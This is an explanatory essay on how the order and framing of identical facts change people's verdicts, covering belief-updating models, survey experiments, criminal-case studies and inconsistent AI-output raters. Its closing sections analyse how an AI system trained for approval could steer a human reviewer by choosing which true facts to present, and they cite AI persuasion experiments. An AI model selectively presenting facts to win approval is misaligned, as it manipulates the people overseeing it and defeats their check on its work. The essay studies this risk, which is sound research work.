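Psychologists study a similar pattern called base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to prior beliefs. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants saw a series of beads and estimated which of two hidden boxes they came from. After eight beads, estimates were higher when the stronger evidence came late than when it came early. This does not show that participants forgot the early evidence, because people can underweight evidence they remember.

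A person with a perfect memory can also show an order effect if she adjusts her opinion by the wrong amount. This is the idea behind the belief-adjustment model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give its core formula for someone who updates after each item:

C_k = C_{k−1} + w_k (s_k − R)

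Here C_k is her belief after the k-th item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s_k is the strength of that item, from −1 to +1. R is the reference point against which she judges it, which is 0 if she simply asks whether the item counts for or against. The weight w_k depends on what she already believes:

- w_k = α C_{k−1} when s_k ≤ R
- w_k = β (1 − C_{k−1}) when s_k > R

The sensitivities α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly she reacts to unfavourable and favourable items. Barnett and colleagues' version corresponds to setting both to 1. Suppose the director starts at 0.5 and reads one item of strength +0.6 and another of strength −0.6:

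- Favourable first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, then 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = **0.32**.
- Unfavourable first: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20, then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = **0.68**.

With a threshold of 0.5, she refuses in the first case and signs in the second. A Bayesian who first moved to 0.80 or 0.20, as she did, would return to 0.5 after seeing equally strong evidence for the other side.

The difference arises because, in the model, bad news removes 60 per cent of her current belief, including any that good news has just added. Good news closes 60 per cent of the remaining gap to certainty, including any part that bad news has just opened. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. Negative information lowers a belief more when the belief is already high, and positive information raises it less.

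If the favourable item has strength a and the unfavourable one −b, the director's final positions under the two orders differ by αβab, wherever she started. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With items of strength +0.2 and −0.2 it is only 0.04, so a director who started at 0.7 would end at about 0.61 or 0.65 and sign in either order. Two favourable items, or two unfavourable ones, give the same result in either order. Under the model, then, order should change decisions mainly when the evidence is strong and mixed, or when the person is already close to her threshold.

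It also matters how often she forms an opinion. If she reads both items before judging either, and treats them as cancelling out, the formula applies once with a combined strength of 0 and she stays at 0.5. Wojciechowski and colleagues report that Hogarth and Einhorn reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that step-by-step judgment tends to produce recency effects. Giving an opinion along the way need not change an ideal reasoner's judgment. A juror who thinks a suspect is 65 per cent likely to be guilty can answer "guilty" when asked and still think it 65 per cent likely afterwards.

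The model has some experimental support. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, found the predicted recency in students who had already learned most of the relevant probabilities from fifty practice trials. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found it in people trained in the task, with stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value. But the model is unlikely to describe everyone, since only about a third of participants in an experiment by the economist Sarnoff showed order dependence. Sarnoff also found that a person's current belief often does not summarize what earlier signals contributed to it, because people process the signals in aggregate. This is a problem for any formula that, like this one, takes only the current belief and the newest item as inputs.

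The formula also fails at the extremes. An item of strength −1 takes belief to 0, which should mean the director considers H refuted. But a later item of strength +0.6 would raise her belief to 0.6, whereas a Bayesian who gave H a probability of zero would stay at zero. So the model is better read as a rough description of how people handle moderate evidence than as a general law.

### When the order is informative

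Responding to the order is sometimes reasonable, because the order can be informative. Barnett and colleagues studied a related inference with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge decides whether their average length is above or below five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may reveal one stick. If the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a six-inch stick, a literal-minded judge should lean slightly towards "longer". But a judge who expects contestants to lead with their best evidence may conclude that none of the other sticks is longer than six inches.

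Of the 723 participants in the analysis, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence, these participants moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where about 50 was neutral. The other 238 stayed at 50.1. Both groups saw the same kinds of stick but differed in what they expected the contestant to show. Similarly, a director who thinks that suppliers always open with their best argument will take a feeble opening paragraph as a sign that the rest of the case is no stronger.

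Timing can be informative too. If a supplier treated its customers badly ten years ago and well last year, the recent record deserves more weight. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* studies a task in which the truth may change without warning, so the ideal strategy gives more weight to later evidence. When people favor later evidence in experiments where the truth is fixed, they may partly be following a habit that is sensible when the world changes. But the dates of the supplier's actions are among the facts, F, and they stay the same whichever report the director reads first.

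In principle, one can defend any order effect as rational by saying that the listener conditioned on the order as well as the facts. Wojciechowski and colleagues call this explanation post hoc because it can't be used to predict whether recency, primacy or no effect will occur. The Stick Contest avoids this objection because Barnett and colleagues asked participants what they expected of the contestants before showing them any evidence. The explanation could also be tested with a director who knows that a coin toss decided the order. An ideal reasoner in her place would ignore the order, so any remaining order effect would need another explanation.

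Other researchers have changed the theory of probability instead. Quantum models of judgment use the probability rules of quantum mechanics, without the physics, because under those rules answering one question can create uncertainty about another. But Wojciechowski and colleagues caution that a judgment is not rational just because a quantum model fits it. Ordinary probability theory is also sometimes sufficient. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) reproduces order effects between survey questions with a Bayesian model that has fewer parameters than the competing quantum model and assumes that respondents already believe the two questions are correlated.

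### Uncertain evidence

Conditioning treats each fact as certain once the reasoner has learned it. In practice the director may read a badly scanned letter in which a former customer seems to blame the contract for his bankruptcy. Let E be the claim that the contract did cause it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases in which an experience moves the probability of E to some new value α short of certainty, without changing what she would believe about H if she knew whether E was true:

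P′(H) = α · P(H | E) + (1 − α) · P(H | not E)

As *Updating Probabilities* (2014) notes, ordinary conditioning is a special case of this rule, with all the probability on one possibility.

Suppose the director thinks the contract has a 0.2 chance of being good for her company if E is true and a 0.8 chance if E is false. Her probability for E starts at 0.5. The letter sets it to 0.7, and a phone call with the customer's accountant sets it to 0.4. If the letter comes first, she finishes at 0.4 for E and 0.56 for H. If the call comes first, she finishes at 0.7 for E and 0.38 for H. Again she signs in one case and refuses in the other, although this time she followed a respectable rule exactly.

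*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes the later evidence in a case like this as overwriting the earlier. It credits Diaconis and Zabell (1982) with the general point that Jeffrey's rule can give different results depending on the order of the evidence. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) notes that order might also matter when two experiences concern different claims that depend on each other.

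Marc Lange (2000) and Carl Wagner (2002) replied that the two sequences differ in their evidence, not just in its order. When the letter comes first, it multiplies the odds on E by about 2.3, from 1:1 to 7:3. If the call has already lowered the odds to 2:3, the letter has to multiply them by 3.5 to reach 7:3. So a letter that leaves her at 0.7 in both sequences must be more convincing when it comes second. If the strength of each experience is instead fixed, so that the letter always multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the call by 2/3, she finishes at 14:9 in either order, which gives about 0.61 for E and 0.43 for H. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* also notes that methods which represent uncertain evidence by likelihoods do not depend on order.

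This reply seems right about ideal reasoners, and it matters in practice. If an AI system gives the director a 70 per cent probability for E, she needs to know whether that figure already allows for the accountant's call. If it does, it is what *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* calls "all things considered" evidence, and multiplying it in as though it were new would count the call twice.

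But the reply counts evidence as the same only when it has the same effect on the reader, and the same documents can affect her differently in a different order. If she finds the letter more convincing straight after a dull spreadsheet than after a lively phone call, the two orders have given her different evidence in Wagner's sense, even though the letter's words have not changed. Someone who wants to inform her can control the words, but has much less control over how strongly they affect her.

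### Undrawn implications

An ideal Bayesian is also *logically omniscient*, which means she has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. No human has done this, so a person can know all the facts and still be surprised by one of their consequences.

Arithmetic gives a clean example because the problem contains all the relevant facts. *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024) recounts a well-known experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to work out either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product written from 8 down to 1. The answer is 40,320 both times, but hardly anyone can work it out in five seconds, so students presumably multiply a few numbers from the left and extrapolate. After three numbers, a student who starts from 1 has reached 6 and a student who starts from 8 has reached 336. Both have the same information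 and have made no mistake so far, but they are extrapolating from very different numbers.

Something similar can happen with a contract. Suppose one clause lets the supplier suspend deliveries when steel prices rise, another makes the company pay a minimum fee every month, and a third counts suspended months towards the term. Together, these clauses mean the company could pay for a year of goods that never arrive. The director may know all three clauses without having noticed this. A contract with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs of clauses and more than four million sets of three, and checking the sets of three at a minute each would take over eight years without a break.

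She will therefore check only some of the combinations, and what she has just read will influence which ones. If she begins with the bankruptcy, she will probably look for ways the contract could ruin her company, and she may find the trap. If she begins with the yearly saving, she may look for ways to save more and discover that two of the discounts can be combined. Both discoveries are correct, but she could stop after either one, feeling that she understands the contract. Whether she decides to sign would then depend on which discovery she had made.

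The same process can change what a later fact seems to mean. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about research with officers who operated Patriot air-defence missiles, Leonard Adelman reported that experienced officers could interpret the same information differently when it arrived in a different order. If they could explain the latest item away, the earlier items dominated; otherwise, the latest item did. In the belief-adjustment model, each item has a fixed strength and only its weight changes, whereas here the strength depends on the story the reader has constructed so far.

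Adding the missing implications to F and telling the director those as well would help with the trap in the three clauses, and a good lawyer would do it. But the implications of 300 clauses are endless, so somebody still has to choose which to mention. We also can't always call her incomplete search an error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that many everyday decision problems take too much computation for anyone to solve optimally. They favour *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent biases are sensible uses of limited thinking power. On that view, the director may be searching as well as anyone with her time and abilities could, and still reach a conclusion that depends on where she began.

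Wording can change a human verdict partly because each way of stating a fact makes some of its consequences easier to see than others. A logically omniscient reader would see that "a heavy loss one year in ten" and "no heavy loss nine years in ten" express the same proposition, so the choice between them could affect her only through what it revealed about the speaker.

### The same beliefs and different verdicts

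The errors so far have been in people's beliefs, which we can correct by comparing them with the ideal reasoner's. Once the director's starting probability and the two likelihood ratios are fixed, the right answer is 4/7, and a director who ends at 0.40 or 0.70 has made a mistake she could fix with a calculator. But her verdict on the contract also depends on her values, which she can't get from a calculation.

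Suppose the contract has a 90 per cent chance each year of saving the company $2 million and a 10 per cent chance of costing it $10 million. The expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10, or $0.8 million a year, so a director who cares only about average profit should sign. A second director thinks a dollar lost in a bad year matters twice as much as a dollar saved in a good one, because a bad year would mean laying people off. Her sum is 1.8 − 2.0, which is negative, so she should refuse. The two directors agree about every probability and every dollar, but they have different *utility functions*, which are numerical descriptions of how much a person wants each outcome. Refusing is the better choice for anyone who gives losses more than 1.8 times the weight of savings, but the terms of the contract don't determine what weight a director should use.

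Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, covers only how a person should act on a utility function once she has one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that it does not address which preferences are acceptable. The ideal reasoner's verdict is therefore immune to presentation only if we also assume that her utility function was settled before she started reading and that reading does not change it.

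This assumption is doubtful for actual people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are "constructed, not basic", meaning that people work them out from their reasons and values when they have to choose. They suggest modelling this in stages. A person first *evaluates* the options separately under different concepts, such as thrift, prudence and fairness. She then *commensurates* these evaluations, trading them off as far as she can in a way that depends on the context, and finally *decides*.

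Presentation could affect the first two stages without changing any belief about the contract. After reading about the bankruptcy, the director may ask herself whether signing would be reckless and weight losses at 2.5. After reading about the saving, she may think about waste and weight them at 1.2. She could pass any test on the facts in both cases, but she refuses in the first, where the sum is 1.8 − 2.5, and signs in the second, where it is 1.8 − 1.2.

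One could object that she may have had a definite weight all along, and that one or both presentations led her to misjudge it, much as a stale palate misleads a taster. Sobel's ice cream test fits this view, since its purpose is to reveal a preference that is already there. If so, conflicting verdicts result from measurement error, which a better presentation would reduce. We cannot tell from the two verdicts alone whether this view is right, because either a misread preference or a newly made one could lead her to refuse on Monday and sign on Tuesday.

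The constructive view has an advantage when a person has no complete ranking to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good, and they cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way. If such a person has to answer anyway, she must settle on some trade-off, and the considerations she met last, or most vividly, could plausibly influence which one she chooses.

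It is less clear how far the constructive view applies. People don't need to construct a preference for not being poisoned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that people store preferences through experience and learning instead of going through every stage each time. A director who has signed fifty supply contracts and lived through two bad years may know how much a loss matters to her before she opens the file, while one who has never seen such a contract is more likely to decide as she reads.

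## How far do verdicts move in experiments when the facts stay the same?

Experiments can show how often people's answers depend on presentation. The usual design is the *split ballot*, in which researchers give two randomly chosen groups different versions of the same material and compare their answers. Nobody sees both versions, so researchers cannot tell whose answers depend on the version, but they can estimate the minimum share of people whose answers do. If 40 per cent say yes to one version and 60 per cent to the other, then, apart from chance differences between the groups, at least a fifth of people would answer the two versions differently.

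The true share can be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* gives an example from American survey data. Asking people first whether they felt alienated from society (such as whether the rich get richer and the poor get poorer) lowered their confidence in major companies overall. Among people in the middle of the alienation scale, the share with a great deal of confidence fell from 33 to 10 per cent, but among the least alienated it rose from 40 to about 52 per cent.

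### Two questions about journalists

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported one of the best-known order effects, from a survey early in the Cold War. Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Support for letting in communist reporters was 36 per cent when that question came first and 73 per cent when it came second. Support for letting in American reporters was 90 per cent when that question came first and 66 per cent when it came second.

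All four figures appear in Stuart Armstrong's post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, which has brought the survey to AI researchers' attention. They match the original to within rounding, but the post describes the respondents as "1950 Americans". The interviews took place in 1948, and the results were published in 1950. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) gives the same figures for the communist reporters and also dates the study to 1950.

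Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment around 1980. The counts in Smith's table of their data imply that about 57 per cent would admit communist reporters when that question came first and about 76 per cent when it came second. The table's column labels seem to be swapped, so these figures follow his text. The gap had shrunk from 37 points to about 19, almost entirely because more people said yes when the communist question came first.

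Most researchers explain the effect by a norm of even-handedness. After saying whether Russia should admit American reporters, or whether America should admit Russian ones, people find it awkward to give the opposite answer to the other question. Smith's breakdown fits this explanation. Among people who would admit communist reporters, at least 96 per cent wanted access for Americans, whichever question came first. Among those who would not, 40 per cent wanted access for Americans if that question came first, but only 22 per cent if it came second.

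However, the headline comparison does not quite hold the facts constant. The group that produced the 36 per cent figure had not yet heard the question about American reporters, while the group that produced the 73 per cent figure had. Someone who noticed the parallel only at the second question might have wanted to change her first answer, but the survey did not let her. So the experiment shows that a relevant comparison can change a verdict, as one would hope it could for an informed person. More troublingly, the comparison made one group more willing to admit communist reporters and the other less willing to demand access for Americans, so being reminded of fairness did not lead both groups to the same policy.

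The effect also appears outside Cold War America. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020), by Stark and colleagues, tested even-handedness and one other order effect on 25,640 people in random samples from 12 countries. More educated people were no less susceptible to either effect, and the strength of the even-handedness effect varied with features of national culture.

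But most survey questions don't show order effects like this. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that many experiments found no order effect, even between closely related questions. Smith checked 358 questions whose position varied in a large American survey in 1988. After correcting for the survey's design, he found 14 significant differences and judged six of them real. Together with a similar check by Schuman and Presser, this suggests an unplanned order effect in roughly one in 40 to 60 questions. Smith thinks this is an underestimate, because surveys usually keep questions on one topic together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other.

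### The disease problem

In the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, only the wording changes. The United States is preparing for a disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people had these options:

- If programme A is adopted, 200 people will be saved.
- If programme B is adopted, there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

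The other group, of 155 people, had these:

- If programme C is adopted, 400 people will die.
- If programme D is adopted, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will die.

A and C seem to be the same programme, as do B and D, but 72 per cent of the first group chose A and only 22 per cent of the second chose C. Every programme has 400 expected deaths, so comparing expected deaths can't settle the choice. The choice depends on how a person feels about gambling with lives, much as the director's verdict depends on how she weighs a loss against a saving.

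Large replications have also found the effect, though it was smaller. In a project called Many Labs, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples. They found an effect of about 0.6 on a standard measure of effect size, compared with about 1.1 in the original. For a choice between two options, 0.6 corresponds to a gap of nearly 30 percentage points, whereas the original gap was 50.

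Critics object that the two descriptions may not convey the same information. "200 people will be saved" can mean that *at least* 200 will be, which leaves open what happens to the other 400. Likewise, "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, programme A saves 200 people or more and programme C saves 200 at most, so a person can consistently prefer A to the gamble and the gamble to C. David Mandel (2014) found that many participants did read the numbers as minimums, and that the framing effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) concluded instead that framing effects survive when the wording removes the ambiguity.

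If Mandel is right, the two groups were judging different programmes, so their choices don't show verdicts changing while the facts stay the same. The ambiguity would still matter to anyone trying to inform the director. She might read "the supplier will deliver 200 units" as a minimum and "the supplier will fall 400 units short" as a warning that the shortfall could be larger, even if the writer meant the same thing by both.

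### The order of evidence in criminal cases

Legal experiments give people more to read. In Poland, Wojciechowski and colleagues recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases. One part of each summary suggested guilt and the other innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts, and in half of the cases they also rated it after the first part.

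Whichever part came last had more influence. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, laypeople rated suspects' guilt 0.21 higher when the incriminating part came second. The difference was 0.14 for judges (a little over one point on the original scale), 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for attorneys. The variation between professions was not statistically significant, but the experiment included so few prosecutors and attorneys that it could easily have missed a real difference.

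People who rated the first part before reading the second gave a more extreme final rating, in the direction of the second part, than people who had only read the first part. This fits the belief-adjustment model, in which forming an opinion after each item encourages recency. So a manager who asked the director for her first impressions halfway through the contract might change the director's final view without telling her anything new.

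The study has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the professionals through the first author's contacts and did not register their predictions in advance. The professionals filled in the booklets at home, so nobody could check that they had read the parts in order. But psychology students who read the same cases under supervision showed both effects. When they judged slightly altered versions three weeks later, the order effect appeared again but the effect of the intermediate rating did not.

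Earlier experiments disagree on the size and even the direction of the effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite one in which a strong prosecution followed by a weak defence led to an average probability of guilt of 0.72, and the reverse order to 0.75. Others found that the first evidence counted for more. One team found that family doctors gave extra weight to the latest information, but another team found no order effect when it re-examined the task in a different format. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that neither the first nor the last evidence has a general advantage, and that jurors are most confident when they hear the evidence as a story.

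These experiments mostly measure error, because a suspect either committed the crime or did not. The Polish results are good evidence that the way facts are presented can still influence people with training and experience. They are less informative about cases like the disease problem, where the choice also depends on values.

### Ratings of AI outputs

People who rate AI outputs also have to make value judgments, such as how harmful a request is. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether raters have preferences before working out how to combine them. It draws on about sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to claim that people often answer questions without having an opinion and often form preferences on the spot. Its new evidence is a re-analysis of two existing sets of ratings,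 PRISM and PluriHarms, and a small original survey.

They first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM, or about a fifth, and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. They emphasise that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of her own pairs, which can fit with a fifth overall only if some raters with many pairs were very consistent. It is harder to explain how the average difference across all the PRISM pairs could be 23.7 points, as reported, when four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15.

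The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, meaning answers from people who have no opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. But they selected these cases because the ratings differed, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also separated the two categories mainly by what people were rating, so the figures don't test whether those people had an opinion. For example, they counted inconsistent ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference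 about.

The PluriHarms analysis is closer to a framing experiment. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, people's ratings of harm differed by 15 points or less in 71 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see that both are dangerous, but someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might not. For that rater, the two wordings did not convey the same facts. In the researchers' own survey, which made smaller changes to wording, about 13 per cent of people gave inconsistent ratings.

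The inconsistency also affected the overall results. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave average harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. The abstract presents this as the amount by which filtering shifts the average, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping one would move the overall average by only about half as much. Some of the gap may also come from the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would lead to better-trained models.

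### Did they have an attitude to report?

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Kalton and Schuman describe two surveys about proposed laws so obscure that few people could have heard of them. Thirty per cent still gave an opinion, but this fell to 10 per cent or less when people were offered a "no opinion" option.

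This suggests a simpler explanation of the experiments. Most Americans in 1948 may never have thought about foreign reporters and may have based their answers on whatever the interviewer had just mentioned. If so, we can learn little from the two percentages about what they valued, and nothing about what they would have said after thinking about it.

Random answering alone could not produce the effect, because about the same share of people would then have said yes in both orders. People without an attitude must also have been picking up a cue from the earlier question, and they are hard to distinguish from people with two weak, conflicting attitudes. Armstrong prefers the second description. He supposes that most respondents had some attachment to a free press and some to their own country, and that the first question brought one of these to mind more strongly. He concludes that it is a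 mistake to ask which values were their real ones.

Some of the largest order effects in Smith's data were among people in the middle of a scale, and he suspected that many of them had non-attitudes, meaning no settled view. But these people were no less educated than others, and they did not say "don't know" more often on other questions. The only sign of non-attitudes was that the middle group on one of the two topics was less likely to vote.

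A better test would ask the same people about the same issue several times, sometimes in the same version and sometimes in the other one. The pattern of their answers would separate the explanations:

| Same version again | Other version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer often changes | Changes about as often | No attitude, or a careless answer |
| Answer stays the same | Stays the same | A settled attitude |
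| Answer stays the same | Changes in a predictable direction | An attitude that depends on presentation |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing raters with both repeated and reworded items, but their data don't include both tests for the same raters. They used repeated exchanges from PRISM and reworded prompts from PluriHarms, whose raters never saw an identical prompt twice. So we can't tell whether the person who rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0 would have rated the first one 100 again the next day.

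A "no opinion" option would also help show whether an order effect comes from non-attitudes. If the effect disappears once people without a view can say so, it probably does. If it remains just as large among those who still answer, that explanation is less convincing. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, asking people beforehand whether they had an opinion typically screened out an extra 20 to 25 per cent, but the balance of opinion among the rest usually stayed about the same. This suggests that the people screened out would have answered much like everyone else, but it doesn't show whether they were the ones most affected by question order.

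### From a few facts to all of them

Even an order effect that passed these tests would not show that *fully informed* verdicts differ. The participants in the disease problem had only a few numbers. The Polish judges had six short summaries, and participants in that study finished all six in 20 to 50 minutes. These experiments support the claim that two people given the same facts can reach different verdicts because of how the facts were presented, but they did not test what those people would say after learning everything relevant.

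More information could reduce the effect. A person who knew everything about the two disease programmes would know that saving 200 people means that 400 die, however the programmes were worded. She would also know how the officials had arrived at their numbers, and whether these were exact or minimums. Someone who had already thought about reporters in both countries would not need an interviewer to remind her of the parallel.

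But she might not settle on one answer. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that the framing effect persisted when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. People were puzzled when the conflict was pointed out. Even after rereading the problems, they wanted the safe option when the question was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about lives lost, and they also wanted to be consistent. They knew the options were equivalent but still did not know which preference to give up.

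A direct test would give people all the material on a difficult choice, including every description that either side considers fair. Half would receive it in one order and half in another. They could reread it, revise their answers or say they had no opinion, and the researchers would ask them again some weeks later. If the two groups ended up with the same verdicts, a lack of information would be a good explanation of the earlier results. If the groups still disagreed and each stood by its own verdicts, this would be evidence that informed verdicts depend on presentation.

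Memory would make answers to the repeated questions hard to interpret. Many students in the Polish follow-up recognised the cases after three weeks, even though names and other details had changed. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, so researchers would need other evidence that she meant it, such as whether it predicts what she does when the choice is real.

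## What happens when an AI system does the informing?

In the survey experiments, each person saw a randomly chosen version of the material. When an AI system explains its own work to the director, the system chooses the version. If developers have trained it to win her approval, the training favours presentations that lead her to sign. In the notation, the system searches the admissible presentations for the p that gives the most favourable v(s(p, F)).

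If every admissible presentation leads the reviewer to the same verdict, the system can't change that verdict by choosing among them. But when her verdict depends on the presentation, her approval mostly reflects what the system's training rewarded. Indeterminacy is then a safety problem, because the system can determine the result of the check she is supposed to be making on it.

### Four facts out of ten

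Suppose ten true facts bear on the contract. Five count +1 in its favour and five count −1 against it, so they sum to zero. The director has time to weigh only four of them. There are 210 ways to choose four facts from ten:

| Favourable facts shown | Total | Number of selections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 5 |
| 1 | −2 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | +2 | 50 |
| 4 | +4 | 5 |

If she signs whenever the total is above zero, 55 of the 210 selections will get her signature. If a system chose at random, she would sign about a quarter of the time, but if it chose in order to get her signature, she would sign every time. A system working for a rival supplier could get a refusal just as reliably. Neither system would have to say anything false, so a fact-checker would find no errors.

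Choosing which facts to show her can also win her approval for a bad contract. If three facts are favourable and seven are unfavourable, the true total is −4, but showing her the three favourable facts and one unfavourable one gives +2. Giving her more time doesn't fully solve the problem. In the original example, even if she could weigh nine facts, leaving out one unfavourable fact would give a total of +1.

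Admissible presentations must not hide facts the reader would care about, but a reader who can weigh only four facts out of ten will always miss six. Requiring a balanced selection, with two facts from each side, means somebody has to know which facts are favourable and how much each one matters, and that depends partly on the reader's values. Small weekly deliveries, for example, may suit a director who has little storage space and annoy one who has plenty.

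### A sceptical listener

The main counter-argument comes from economics. In 1981 Paul Milgrom analysed a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. He showed that silence does not help the seller if the buyer is sceptical enough.

Suppose quality has five equally common grades, from 1 to 5, and the buyer starts by assuming that a silent seller's product is average, which is grade 3. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 will then prove their quality, because they gain by it. The average grade among those still silent falls to 2, so sellers with grade 3 prove theirs too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and sellers with grade 2 do the same. Only grade 1 is left, so the buyer can infer that any silent seller has a grade 1 product. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI systems, the director would only need to be suspicious of whatever a system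 left out.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The buyer knows what the seller could disclose, and knows that the seller has this information.
- The seller can prove what is true and cannot make false claims.
- Disclosure is cheap, and the buyer can take in everything.
- The buyer knows which way the seller wants to influence her.
- The buyer actually draws the sceptical conclusion.

The director with time for four facts doesn't meet the third condition, but scepticism still helps her. Suppose each of the ten facts is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, independently of the others, and the system shows her four favourable ones. If she thinks they are a random sample, she should think it 89 per cent likely that favourable facts outnumber unfavourable ones overall. If she knows that the system always picks the four most favourable facts, she should think it only 46 per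 cent likely, because 83 per cent of contracts have at least four favourable facts. Scepticism keeps her from overrating the contract, but she still can't tell a contract with four favourable facts from one with ten.

The first condition fails when the AI system knows facts she cannot imagine. If a summary doesn't mention a cap on damages, an experienced director will notice and assume the worst. But suppose the system has worked out that the supplier, its insurer and its backup supplier all depend on the same port. If this has never occurred to her, she will not notice that the summary leaves it out. She could assume the system is always hiding something, but this would apply equally to good and bad contracts, so it wouldn't help her choose between them.

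The fourth and fifth conditions are doubtful too. She knows what a human supplier wants, but even the developers of an AI system may not be sure what their training has made it pursue. And in the Stick Contest, about a third of participants did not expect contestants to show their strongest stick, although they knew that each contestant wanted to win. A second AI system with the opposite aim could mention what the first one left out, which is one reason for having AI systems debate each other.

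### Experiments on persuasion with information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how well AI systems change people's minds. 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

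Providing facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers gave the models. It moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that instruction, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues also found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

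In one part of the 2025 work, Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to a system that chooses how to present information based on the verdict it will produce. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models tested, but it also led them to make more claims and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

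Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

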